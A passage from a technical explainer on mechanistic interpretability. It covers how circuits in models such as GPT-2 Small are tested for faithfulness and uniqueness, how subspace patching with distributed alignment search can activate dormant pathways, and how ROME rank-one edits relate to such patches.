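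2. The circuit accounts for the model's performance whichever components remain. For every set S of components that researchers leave running, F(S) should be close to F(S ∩ C), the performance of the part of S that belongs to the circuit. Faithfulness checks this when S is the whole model, and the removal test checks it when S is everything outside the circuit. The completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues covers more sets but always keeps or removes the outside components together, so it can miss components that cancel one another. Outside the 79-head circuit, for example, removing the heads in the first 20 layers lowered the margin for rarer labels by 0.29, while removing those in the last eight layers raised it by 0.17.

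3. The agreement holds on individual prompts and for the whole output. Average scores can hide errors in opposite directions, and a logit difference covers only two of the possible answers.

4. The ablation removes all the information that the behaviour depends on, without otherwise disrupting the model. Averages and source activations preserve whatever is the same across the prompts, so the researcher has to specify which information the circuit may take for granted. Zeros remove that information but may disturb later components. A result that holds under several suitable ablations is more convincing than one that depends on a single choice.

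5. The same agreement holds when researchers remove edges instead of components. A test that ablates only components can identify which ones matter, but it leaves every connection between the remaining components open and so does not show which routes the effect takes.

Nobody can check the second condition for every set of components, even in GPT-2 Small, where 156 components form about 10^47 sets. Researchers can instead report the largest disagreement they found and how they searched for it. For the IOI circuit, the disagreement found in ten greedy searches was 3.09, compared with a full logit difference of 3.56. A single disagreement that large shows that a circuit is incomplete, but such a search tests too few sets to show that a circuit is complete.

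## Whether a behaviour has only one circuit

A circuit may be incomplete because it leaves out a few components, or because the model contains a second circuit that produces the same behaviour, as in the example of the two parallel mechanisms. In the second case, each circuit can pass the faithfulness test, but neither contains all the pathways. The two circuits may share some edges, as long as the shared edges cannot produce the behaviour alone.

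A search can return different circuits even when the model has no redundancy, because the search may be noisy or the definition of a circuit may be loose enough to admit several. Only redundancy implies that the behaviour would survive if one circuit were removed.

Researchers usually compare two circuits with the Jaccard index (intersection over union), which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 1,000 edges that share 500 have an index of 500/1,500, or 33%. The overlap expected by chance grows with circuit size. In GPT-2 Small's graph of 32,491 edges, it is 1.6% for two random sets of 1,000 edges and 18% for two sets of 10,000.

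### Counting the circuits that pass a test

Researchers can test every possible circuit in a very small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every sub-network with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

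They then asked what algorithm each circuit could be running. An interpretation assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron and divides the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that always match the gate's output. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Knowing which neurons were in a circuit was therefore not enough to determine what they computed.

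Starting from an algorithm did not give a unique answer either. The researchers took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searched the same network for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They scored each match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Both algorithms achieved perfect scores, with a total of 159 different mappings onto the neurons.

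The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, even though the search skipped the largest circuits. The count fell as networks were trained to compute more gates at once, up to about four, which suggests that spare capacity partly explains the high counts.

These figures overstate the number of distinct mechanisms because they count a circuit and a larger circuit containing it as two. XOR also has only four input combinations, so a circuit has few cases to get right. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation.

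Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can search for a second circuit that shares few edges with the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this in GPT-2 Small. Their method uses gradient descent to choose which edges to keep, and sets all other edges to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

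On the IOI task, this gave two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each scored the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tests of grammar and code completion, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and their accuracies were between 91% and 100%.

The two IOI circuits differ much less in their components, which overlap by 64.2%, than in their edges. The low edge overlap therefore reflects different connections between many of the same heads and MLP layers. However, each circuit uses about 70% of the model's components, so two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

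Chen, Jin and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting such pairs. If the effects of edges approximately add up, and there are far more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, some circuits with few edges in common must have nearly the same effect. This counting argument shows that two circuits agree with each other, but the proof assumes that both stay close to the full model. The argument gets weaker as researchers test more prompts or compare more of the output, because more outputs become distinguishable.

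### Whether the second circuit is a separate pathway

According to Chen, Jin and colleagues, the alternative circuits are active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads that respond to an ablation. Their main test does not establish this, because it runs each circuit with every other edge set to zero. A subgraph that can do the task in those conditions may contribute little to the intact model's answer.

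Their removal test raises another doubt. Without the first IOI circuit, the rest of the model chose the right name 46.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though it still contained all but 96 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either some of the shared edges are essential to both circuits, or edges outside the second circuit stop it from working. Removing only the 1,062 edges of the first circuit that are not in the second would help distinguish these explanations.

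The researchers intersected many IOI circuits to find shared edges. This gave a set of 11 edges that was still more than 90% accurate. Within that set, a chain of three edges was 86.7% accurate. The chain runs from the token vectors to the first MLP layer, then to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

McDougall and colleagues studied this head, a copy-suppression head that lowers the logit of the token it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, its queries and keys receive no input, so it cannot select a particular name. It probably attends equally to every position and therefore suppresses "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", which appears once, which would usually give the right answer. But in the intact model, the head lowers the right answer's logit. A circuit can therefore be accurate by using a component in a way the model does not.

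Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not essential. When they excluded all three, their search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. It succeeded when they split the task in two, according to whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence. But within each half, a circuit can succeed by always copying the name in the same position, without detecting which name repeats, so the new circuits may solve an easier problem.

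### Noise in the search

Circuits can differ even without the penalty on shared edges. When Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only the random seed, two IOI circuits overlapped by 18.5%. Across 20 runs, the circuits averaged 987 edges and almost perfect accuracy. Only 20 edges appeared in every circuit, while 6,560 appeared in at least one. With the penalty, the number of edges common to every circuit fell to 11.

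ACDC has no random seed, but it tests attention heads within a layer in an arbitrary order. Changing this order gave IOI circuits that averaged 353 edges. All the runs shared 174 edges, and 608 appeared in at least one. Some of this variation comes from OR structures, where the search keeps only one of several interchangeable edges. We therefore cannot tell from low overlap between runs whether the search made errors or chose among equally good routes.

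Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits also differ because of the inputs used to find them. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. The task stays the same whether the words are common or rare, so they drew words from four frequency bands and added a condition with mixed frequencies. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

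| Model | Mean overlap, same frequency band | Mean overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% |

Changing the frequency band lowered the overlap by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points, which was statistically reliable, but repeating the search with new prompts from the same band had a much larger effect. A researcher who extracted one circuit for rare words and one for common words from Pythia-1.4B would find that most of their edges differed, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model uses two mechanisms.

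The circuits from repeated searches nevertheless worked about equally well. When Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on prompts from another draw of the same band, its accuracy was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on the draw used to find it. They recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. This removes edges that appear by chance, but can also remove a redundant route that the search selects only occasionally.

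### How the definition affects the number of circuits

How much circuits overlap depends heavily on the criterion for matching the model. Chen, Jin and colleagues used Edge Pruning with two objectives. When IOI circuits only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, the lowest overlap was 34.0%. In a code-completion task, the lowest overlaps were 10.9% and 34.4%, respectively. The looser criterion therefore explains part of why multiple circuits were found, but the stricter one still did not give a unique circuit.

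The type of ablation can also determine what belongs to the circuit, as in the compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues studied. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected MLP neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 neurons had a similar effect on new questions.

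But replacing the same neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations were nearly constant, with a size of about 2.5 and a typical deviation from their average of 0.12. The model depends on these neurons having roughly their usual values, but there is no evidence that they carry information about a particular country. A search that ablates with zeros would include them in the circuit, while one that uses activations from other questions would leave them out.

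Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices together on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small: the objective for scoring edges, the ablation method, the source of corrupted activations, the evaluation metric, the threshold for choosing circuit size, the prompt template and the random seed. All the options came from published code. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

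To measure how much these differences matter, Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. Each statement gives the part of the model that contains most of the circuit and a broad size class. Two combinations produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of circuits) placed the behaviour in the early layers and used the largest size class. The next most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers and used the smallest.

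Random noise caused little of this disagreement. Fixing the seed, which selected the test prompts, reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.09 percentage points. Fixing the evaluation metric reduced it most, to 59.4%. Much of the rest came from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statement, the rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore contain some consistent information about where the behaviour is located, but a single circuit is weak evidence of that location.

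### One mechanism or several

Makou and colleagues argue that their different circuits describe one mechanism at too fine a grain. They started with the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found for only one frequency band. Adding these edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band, whereas edges serving a special mechanism for one band should mainly improve accuracy there. In models above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges found in all five and the full circuits.

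The researchers checked that this test could detect separate mechanisms by training small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different groups of components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 78.9%, compared with 21.1% for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

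Another of their tests provides less support than its scores suggest. They replaced the entire residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. But they reported results for the most effective layer, which was the last layer in three of the five models. Patching there replaces nearly everything the output depends on, so it would succeed whatever circuits the model had used to compute the answer.

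Mahale rejects the idea that different circuits are functionally interchangeable. Interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. By Makou and colleagues' measure, pairs of IOI circuits were both right or both wrong 60.3% of the time. But circuits with similar accuracy would match fairly often even if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.015, where 0 is the agreement expected from accuracy alone and 1 is perfect agreement.

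However, many of these circuits could not do the task. About a third had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were around 51% accurate. More than half were selected using comprehensiveness, which measures how much damage removing a circuit causes, so they did not have to work alone. A lack of agreement between circuits that perform near chance is not evidence about whether two working circuits use the same mechanism. By contrast, every circuit that Makou and colleagues compared kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own frequency band, except for two circuits in the smallest model.

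The larger IOI circuits are a better test. Their accuracy reached 95%, but kappa still did not exceed 0.047 at any size. The two circuits mostly gave the same answers because both were usually right, and their errors were largely unrelated.

In models above 70 million parameters, pairs of copying circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, which Makou and colleagues present as support for functional equivalence. But the circuits' average accuracies ranged from 88% to 96%, and two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were completely unrelated. The agreement therefore adds almost no evidence that the circuits behave alike on individual prompts.

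The two sets of results do not directly conflict. One concerns average accuracy across frequency bands on a copying task in Pythia, and the other concerns errors on individual IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small. Circuits can have the same average accuracy but make different errors, either because they use different mechanisms or because they omit different supporting edges from the same mechanism. Kappa alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Transfer between frequency bands cannot either, because if a model had two mechanisms that each copied any word, a circuit containing either would work in every band.

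The strongest evidence for a single copying mechanism is that its main heads recur across conditions. The task is a form of induction, and between 85% and 100% of the standard induction mechanism appeared in the core shared by all conditions. The circuits therefore look like variants of one mechanism when compared by their heads, but their edges differ substantially, and the choice of edges affects accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping every outgoing connection from the shared core's components, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by 85 percentage points.

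### Evidence for real redundancy

Several groups of components can each be enough to change an answer without being separate mechanisms. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The right answer is "Scar", and the intermediate answer is "Simba". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the intermediate answer more likely than the right one in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with random neurons never did.

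A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that reversed the preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the model and question. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

This can happen without two independent mechanisms, because the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose each of four neurons moves the logit difference by 2 in favour of "Simba". If "Scar" leads by 3, any two neurons reverse the preference, so the four can be divided into two sufficient pairs. If "Scar" leads by 7 instead, the same four neurons are all necessary.

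Yavuz found separate sufficient subsets in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact split is exploratory. Part of the patch's effect was general disruption. Patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question reduced the right answer's lead by a median of at least 85% in each model, although those activations contained no information about the relevant intermediate answer.

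These subsets also differ from circuits because patching them is enough to change the model's answer while everything else keeps running, whereas a faithful circuit has to produce the answer with everything else ablated. Finding two subsets that can each change the answer therefore does not show that the model has two ways of producing the original answer.

Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect either redundant mechanisms or several minimal descriptions of one mechanism, and say that researchers would need to ablate multiple circuits to tell which. For two faithful circuits, researchers could remove the edges unique to each one separately and then remove both sets together, leaving the shared edges in place each time. If the behaviour survives each separate removal but not the joint one, the model has redundant routes, at least under that ablation. The Name Movers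 and their backups come close to this pattern. The nearly disjoint IOI circuits can each do the task in isolation, but the evidence so far does not show that either can replace the other inside the model.

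## How patching a subspace can activate a dormant pathway

Patching a component's whole activation replaces everything the component carries. The S-Inhibition heads, for example, write both the identity and position of the repeated name, so swapping their outputs changes both signals unless the two prompts share one of them. To follow a single signal, researchers use subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions. Self-repair can hide the effect of a component that the model uses. Subspace patching can introduce a new kind of error, in which the patch produces an effect through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

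### Why researchers patch directions

Patching single neurons would be simpler, but a network need not give each variable its own neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a small network that computes logical AND. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons that each hold a mixture of the inputs:

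h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 (true if positive)

Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Replacing the value of x₁ inside the network should change the answer from false to true. Patching h₁ alone gives an output of −0.26, and patching h₂ alone gives −0.86, so the answer stays false. When x₁ changes from 0 to 1, the hidden activation moves along the direction (0.94, 0.34). Patching that direction gives 0.08, so the answer becomes true. The network represents x₁ separately, along a direction that combines both neurons.

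Many studies suggest that language models also represent features as directions that do not line up with neurons. To patch along a direction v, a vector of length 1, one first computes the projection p of each activation on v, which measures how far the activation extends in that direction. The base activation then moves along v until its projection equals the source's:

patched activation = base activation + (p source − p base) · v

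Everything perpendicular to v keeps its base value. In the AND network, p is 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run, so the patch adds v. Patching a subspace with several dimensions means doing the same for each of a set of perpendicular directions that span it.

### Distributed alignment search

Researchers rarely know the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it by gradient descent:

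1. Write down an algorithm that might describe what the network does, and choose one of its intermediate variables.
2. Choose a site in the network and the number of dimensions, k, that might hold this variable.
3. Draw a base and a source input. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base input if the chosen variable had its value from the source input.
4. Rotate the base and source activations with the same matrix, replace the first k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, and rotate the result back. Let the network finish its computation.
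5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's answer, and adjust the rotation to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. After many such steps, compute the interchange intervention accuracy, which shows how often the two now agree.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that compares two pairs of objects. The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The proposed algorithm first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. DAS found subspaces for these intermediate results with 100% accuracy, while a search over groups of neurons reached 60%.

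We can't tell what a subspace represents from a perfect score alone. In BERT, DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", again with 100% accuracy. A second search within that subspace showed that it could be split almost perfectly into representations of the two words, so it might not represent the relation between them.

Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks, which answer at chance. In small networks, DAS could not raise accuracy above chance, and they concluded that it cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. But accuracy rose when they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. With enough dimensions to search, DAS can find a subspace that controls an untrained network's output.

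### How variation in one direction moves another

A patch along v changes the output as intended only if the base and source activations have different projections on v and later components respond when the activation moves along v. A direction that the model uses to carry the signal meets both conditions. Makelov and colleagues showed that v can also meet them by combining two directions that each meet only one.

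One of these directions is causally disconnected, meaning that no change along it affects the output. The other is dormant. Its values are nearly the same across the inputs under study, so patching in a value from one of those inputs hardly changes the output, but moving it to some other value would.

Let d be a disconnected direction along which the source and base activations differ by Δ. Let m be a dormant direction, perpendicular to d, along which they are equal. Both have length 1, and v is an equal mixture of them:

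v = (d + m) / √2

The dormant half contributes nothing to the difference between the projections, so

p source − p base = Δ / √2

and the patch produces

patched activation = base activation + (Δ/2) · d + (Δ/2) · m

The movement along d has no effect on the output, but the movement along m does, even though neither the base run nor the source run contained any movement along m. The size of this movement depends on Δ, so the output changes exactly when the two inputs differ in the feature under study, as it would if v carried the feature.

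The effect depends on patching a single direction that combines d and m. Patching d alone doesn't affect the output because later components don't use d, and patching m alone changes nothing because its base and source values are equal. Patching the full two-dimensional subspace also has no effect, because each direction then receives its own source value and m doesn't change. Patching a subspace can therefore have a smaller effect than patching one direction within it.

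Patching along a mixture in other proportions, v = d cos α + m sin α, moves the activation along m by Δ cos α sin α. This shift is largest at α = 45 degrees, where it equals Δ/2. A search for the strongest effect should therefore combine a disconnected and a dormant direction in about equal parts, if both are available.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues give an example with a single number x as input and three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃. The input weights are (1, 0, 1), so the units have values (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but changing it would change the output. Unit h₃ carries the value of x to the output.

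Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching different parts of the hidden layer gives:

| What is patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (base run) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the whole layer | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

For the mixed direction, the projection is 1/√2 in the base run and 5/√2 in the source run. Multiplying the difference, 4/√2, by the direction gives (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the hidden units changes them from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as patching h₃ would give.

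But h₃ still has its base value of 1. The other 4 in the output comes from h₂, which contributes nothing when the network runs normally. No input produces the hidden state (3, 2, 1). The output weight of 2 on h₂ exactly offsets the factor of one half in the derivation. With a weight of 1, the patch would move the output only to 3.

For any base input x and source input x′, patching the mixed direction gives the hidden state ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output x′. The mixed direction therefore has perfect interchange intervention accuracy, just like h₃, and testing more inputs would not distinguish the two.

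Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in this network depend on the choice of axes. If one rotates the axes to make the mixed direction one of them, that direction carries the input to the output, and h₃ becomes a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. In their transformer experiments, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

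### The name-position signal in GPT-2 Small

An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 neuron activations from the residual stream, and an output matrix maps these to the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the stream. The matrix sends at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations, or three quarters of them, to zero, so these dimensions are causally disconnected from the layer's output. Any direction in the neuron activations therefore splits into a disconnected part and a connected part. If a patch works by activating a dormant pathway, patching the connected part alone should have little effect.

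Makelov and colleagues applied this test to the position signal of the S-Inhibition heads. They used DAS to learn one direction in the neurons of MLP layer 8 and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. Both sites lie between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers. Earlier work had found no significant contribution from MLP layer 8.

The prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the names. For example, one was "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the other began "Then, John and Mary". The right answer is "Mary" for both, but the position signal differs, so patching the signal from the second prompt into the first should shift the Name Movers' attention from "Mary" to "John".

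The researchers measured the percentage by which the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell. A fall of 100% means the names have equal logits, and a larger fall means the model prefers the wrong name. They tested the directions on a sentence template, names, objects and places that they had not used in training.

| What is patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
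| the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| its readable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| its remaining part | 0% | 13.9% |
| the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, patching the learned direction removed almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole layer slightly increased it. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminated most of the effect, even though that part has no effect on its own. The two parts of the direction had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the derivation predicts.

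Patching the readable part still gave 13.5%, so it was not completely dormant. If the effect is proportional to movement along the readable part, these figures imply that the activations differed roughly six times as much along the disconnected part as along the readable part.

The MLP layer's output confirms that the patch created a new contribution. Makelov and colleagues computed the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention from one name to the other. In ordinary runs, the layer's output along this direction hardly depended on the order of the names. After the patch, it depended strongly on the order, with the opposite sign.

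The residual-stream direction behaved quite differently. Every direction at this site is readable by some later component, so the researchers counted as readable only the 192 dimensions that affect the three Name Movers' queries. Removing the part of the learned direction outside those dimensions made little difference. The learned direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one computed from the Name Movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the S-Inhibition heads wrote different amounts along the learned direction for the two name orders.

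This is good evidence that DAS found the real position signal in the residual stream. However, patching the learned direction changed the output more than patching the whole stream did, and later work has studied this effect more generally.

The direction learned in the MLP layer imitates a real signal less completely than the residual-stream direction does. Patching it made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. A researcher using interchange intervention accuracy, the measure used with DAS, would have rejected the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because four heads write the position signal and three heads are its main readers, so they don't expect one component to reverse the answer alone. They estimate that three components with effects this large would reliably reverse it.

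### More dimensions and random weights

A single direction might not capture a signal that the MLP layer represents in many dimensions, so Makelov and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100-dimensional subspaces. These patches reduced the logit difference more than before, by 62% in the MLP layer and 190% in the residual stream, and reversed 13% and 89% of the answers, respectively.

They then split each of the 100 directions into its readable and remaining parts, and patched the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span. For the residual stream, they defined the readable part using the queries of one Name Mover. The new subspace contains the original one, but patching it sets each part separately to its own source value. The effect dropped from 62% to 17% in the MLP layer and stayed about the same in the residual stream, at 200%. So the original effect in the MLP layer still came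 mainly from disconnected directions changing the values along readable ones.

The researchers also tested whether the effect depends on anything the MLP layer has learned. They created an MLP layer with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as the real layer's. They left the real layer in place because replacing it might have damaged the model's text. They then trained a direction in the random layer's neurons, patched along it, and added the resulting change in the random layer's output to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the direction in the real layer did.

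The random layer contained no learned information about names. It received the position signal because the S-Inhibition heads had already written it into the residual stream, and it could influence the answer because the Name Movers read the stream afterwards. The untrained networks of Geiger and colleagues had no trained components before or after the patched layer, which may explain why DAS needed a much wider layer to control them.

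Makelov and colleagues call this effect an interpretability illusion, a description that Wu and colleagues disputed in a reply in 2024.

### Why many MLP layers should contain such directions

The success with random weights suggests that an MLP layer's position in the model matters more than what it computes. Makelov and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Suppose that component A writes a feature along some direction of the residual stream, a later component B reads it, and an MLP layer between them plays no part in the task. Circuits often have this structure, because their components communicate across several layers and most MLP layers have little effect on any one task.

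The neurons of this MLP layer should contain a suitable dormant direction. In GPT-2 Small, the output matrix of every MLP layer has full rank, so for any direction in the residual stream, some pattern of neuron activity can write along it. One such pattern would write A's feature. The layer does not normally write this feature during the task, so the pattern should hardly vary with the feature, but a patch that activates the pattern will affect B.

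The neurons should also contain a disconnected direction that varies with the feature. The feature is present in the layer's input, and the input matrix preserves it because it also has full rank. The nonlinear step that follows could erase it, so the researchers tested how much information survives. Linear regressions on the neurons' activations explained an average of 71% of the variance in the residual stream's projections onto random directions.

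In a related test, they shifted the residual stream forwards or backwards along a random direction by 0.1% of its length. A linear classifier correctly identified which way it had moved from the neuron activations in 83% of cases. To check the disconnected dimensions, they compared the geometry of activations before the nonlinear step with their geometry in those dimensions afterwards. The two matched closely in every layer except the first, so a feature in the input is likely to vary along some disconnected direction too.

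The argument gives good reason to expect mixed directions in many MLP layers, but it does not predict how strong their effects will be. A feature may vary only slightly along the disconnected directions, or B may need a larger change than a patch can produce. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the effect on two tasks in models from the GPT-2 family. They say it is likely to occur more widely, but that this has not been proved.

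"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" recommends looking for subspaces at bottlenecks, especially in the residual stream. When researchers patch the neurons of one MLP layer, the real signal can bypass the patch by staying in the stream. It cannot bypass a patch to the stream itself at the position where later components read the signal.

This advice reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The hidden layer of the three-unit network is a bottleneck, since everything reaches the output through it, yet patching the mixed direction there still changes the output. The residual stream after layer 8 is safer partly because the later attention heads together read all of its dimensions, so no direction is completely disconnected. Some directions may still matter very little for a particular task. Makelov and colleagues therefore also recommend checking which components write to the learned direction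 and which read it, instead of relying on the output alone.

### Changing recalled facts in GPT-2 XL

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect in factual recall. They chose 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly, covering eight kinds of relation. For example, they tried to change the model's answer for the location of the Eiffel Tower from "Paris" to "Rome" by patching from a prompt about the Colosseum. They used DAS to learn a direction in the neurons of an MLP layer and patched it at the last token of the landmark's name.

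Unlike the MLP direction in the IOI experiment, the learned directions often changed the answer. But the effect disappeared when the researchers patched only the readable part, and patching the whole layer hardly changed the balance between the two answers. Makelov and colleagues' conference paper reports that the difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the disconnected part and about 0.4 with the readable part, so the disconnected part supplied most of the variation that moved the readable part.

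Each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts, so these results do not show that one direction would work for other landmarks. They do show that changing a fact through an MLP layer does not establish that the layer stores it. This matters beyond patching because researchers had already used a similar intervention on a model's weights as evidence of where facts are stored.

### Editing a fact with a rank-one change

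Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for stored facts with causal tracing, their noise-based form of activation patching. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the model's answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP contributions at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts at that token.

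To test this, they developed ROME, which stands for rank-one model editing. It treats the output matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory that returns a stored value when it receives a particular key. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, one proceeds as follows:

1. Find the key k, the neuron activations that represent the Eiffel Tower. ROME averages the activations at the last token of its name over 50 different preceding texts.
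2. Use gradient descent to find a layer output t that makes the model answer "Rome". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a".
3. Change W so that it returns t when it receives k, while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

new W = W + a bᵀ, where a = t − Wk and b = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C describes how the neuron activations vary together on ordinary text. The vector b is scaled so that b · k = 1, which makes the edited layer return exactly t for the key. For any other activation x, the edit adds the vector (b · x)a, which is small when x has little in common with k. The edit has rank one because it always adds a multiple of the same vector, a.

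Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more likely than the true one for essentially all of the edited prompts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not have been affected, the true answer was more likely in 75.4% of cases after editing, down from 78.1%. Edits generalised best when made at the last token of the subject and around layer 18, which roughly matched the tracing results. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

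### Why an edit resembles a subspace patch

Patching an MLP layer's neurons along v changes the layer's output by (p source − p base) · Wv. A ROME edit changes it by (b · x) · a. Both interventions add a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by a single number computed from the neuron activations.

Makelov and colleagues proved that every one-dimensional patch has a matching rank-one edit, which adds abᵀ to the layer's weight matrix. Here a is the change that the patch makes in the layer's output, and b is any vector for which b · x = 1, where x is the base activation. At the patched token, the edited layer gives exactly the same output as the patched layer. The edit also applies at every other token, which could change the answer, but the difference was negligible in their experiments with the 40 pairs of facts.

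The reverse holds only approximately. A direction of length 1 limits how much a patch can add, and ROME edits often exceed that limit. Makelov and colleagues therefore used a more general intervention that replaces the activation x with x − (v · x)v, where v can have any length. They chose the readable part of v so that the intervention wrote along a, as the edit does. They could then choose the disconnected part so that v · x followed the signal the edit takes from b · x.

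In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL's 48, this intervention closely matched ROME, raising the false answer's probability by a similar amount and disturbing the layer's other outputs about as much. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of v, the intervention achieved less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability. The intervention therefore depended almost entirely on a disconnected direction to determine when to write the new answer.

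### Why editing can work where tracing does not find the fact

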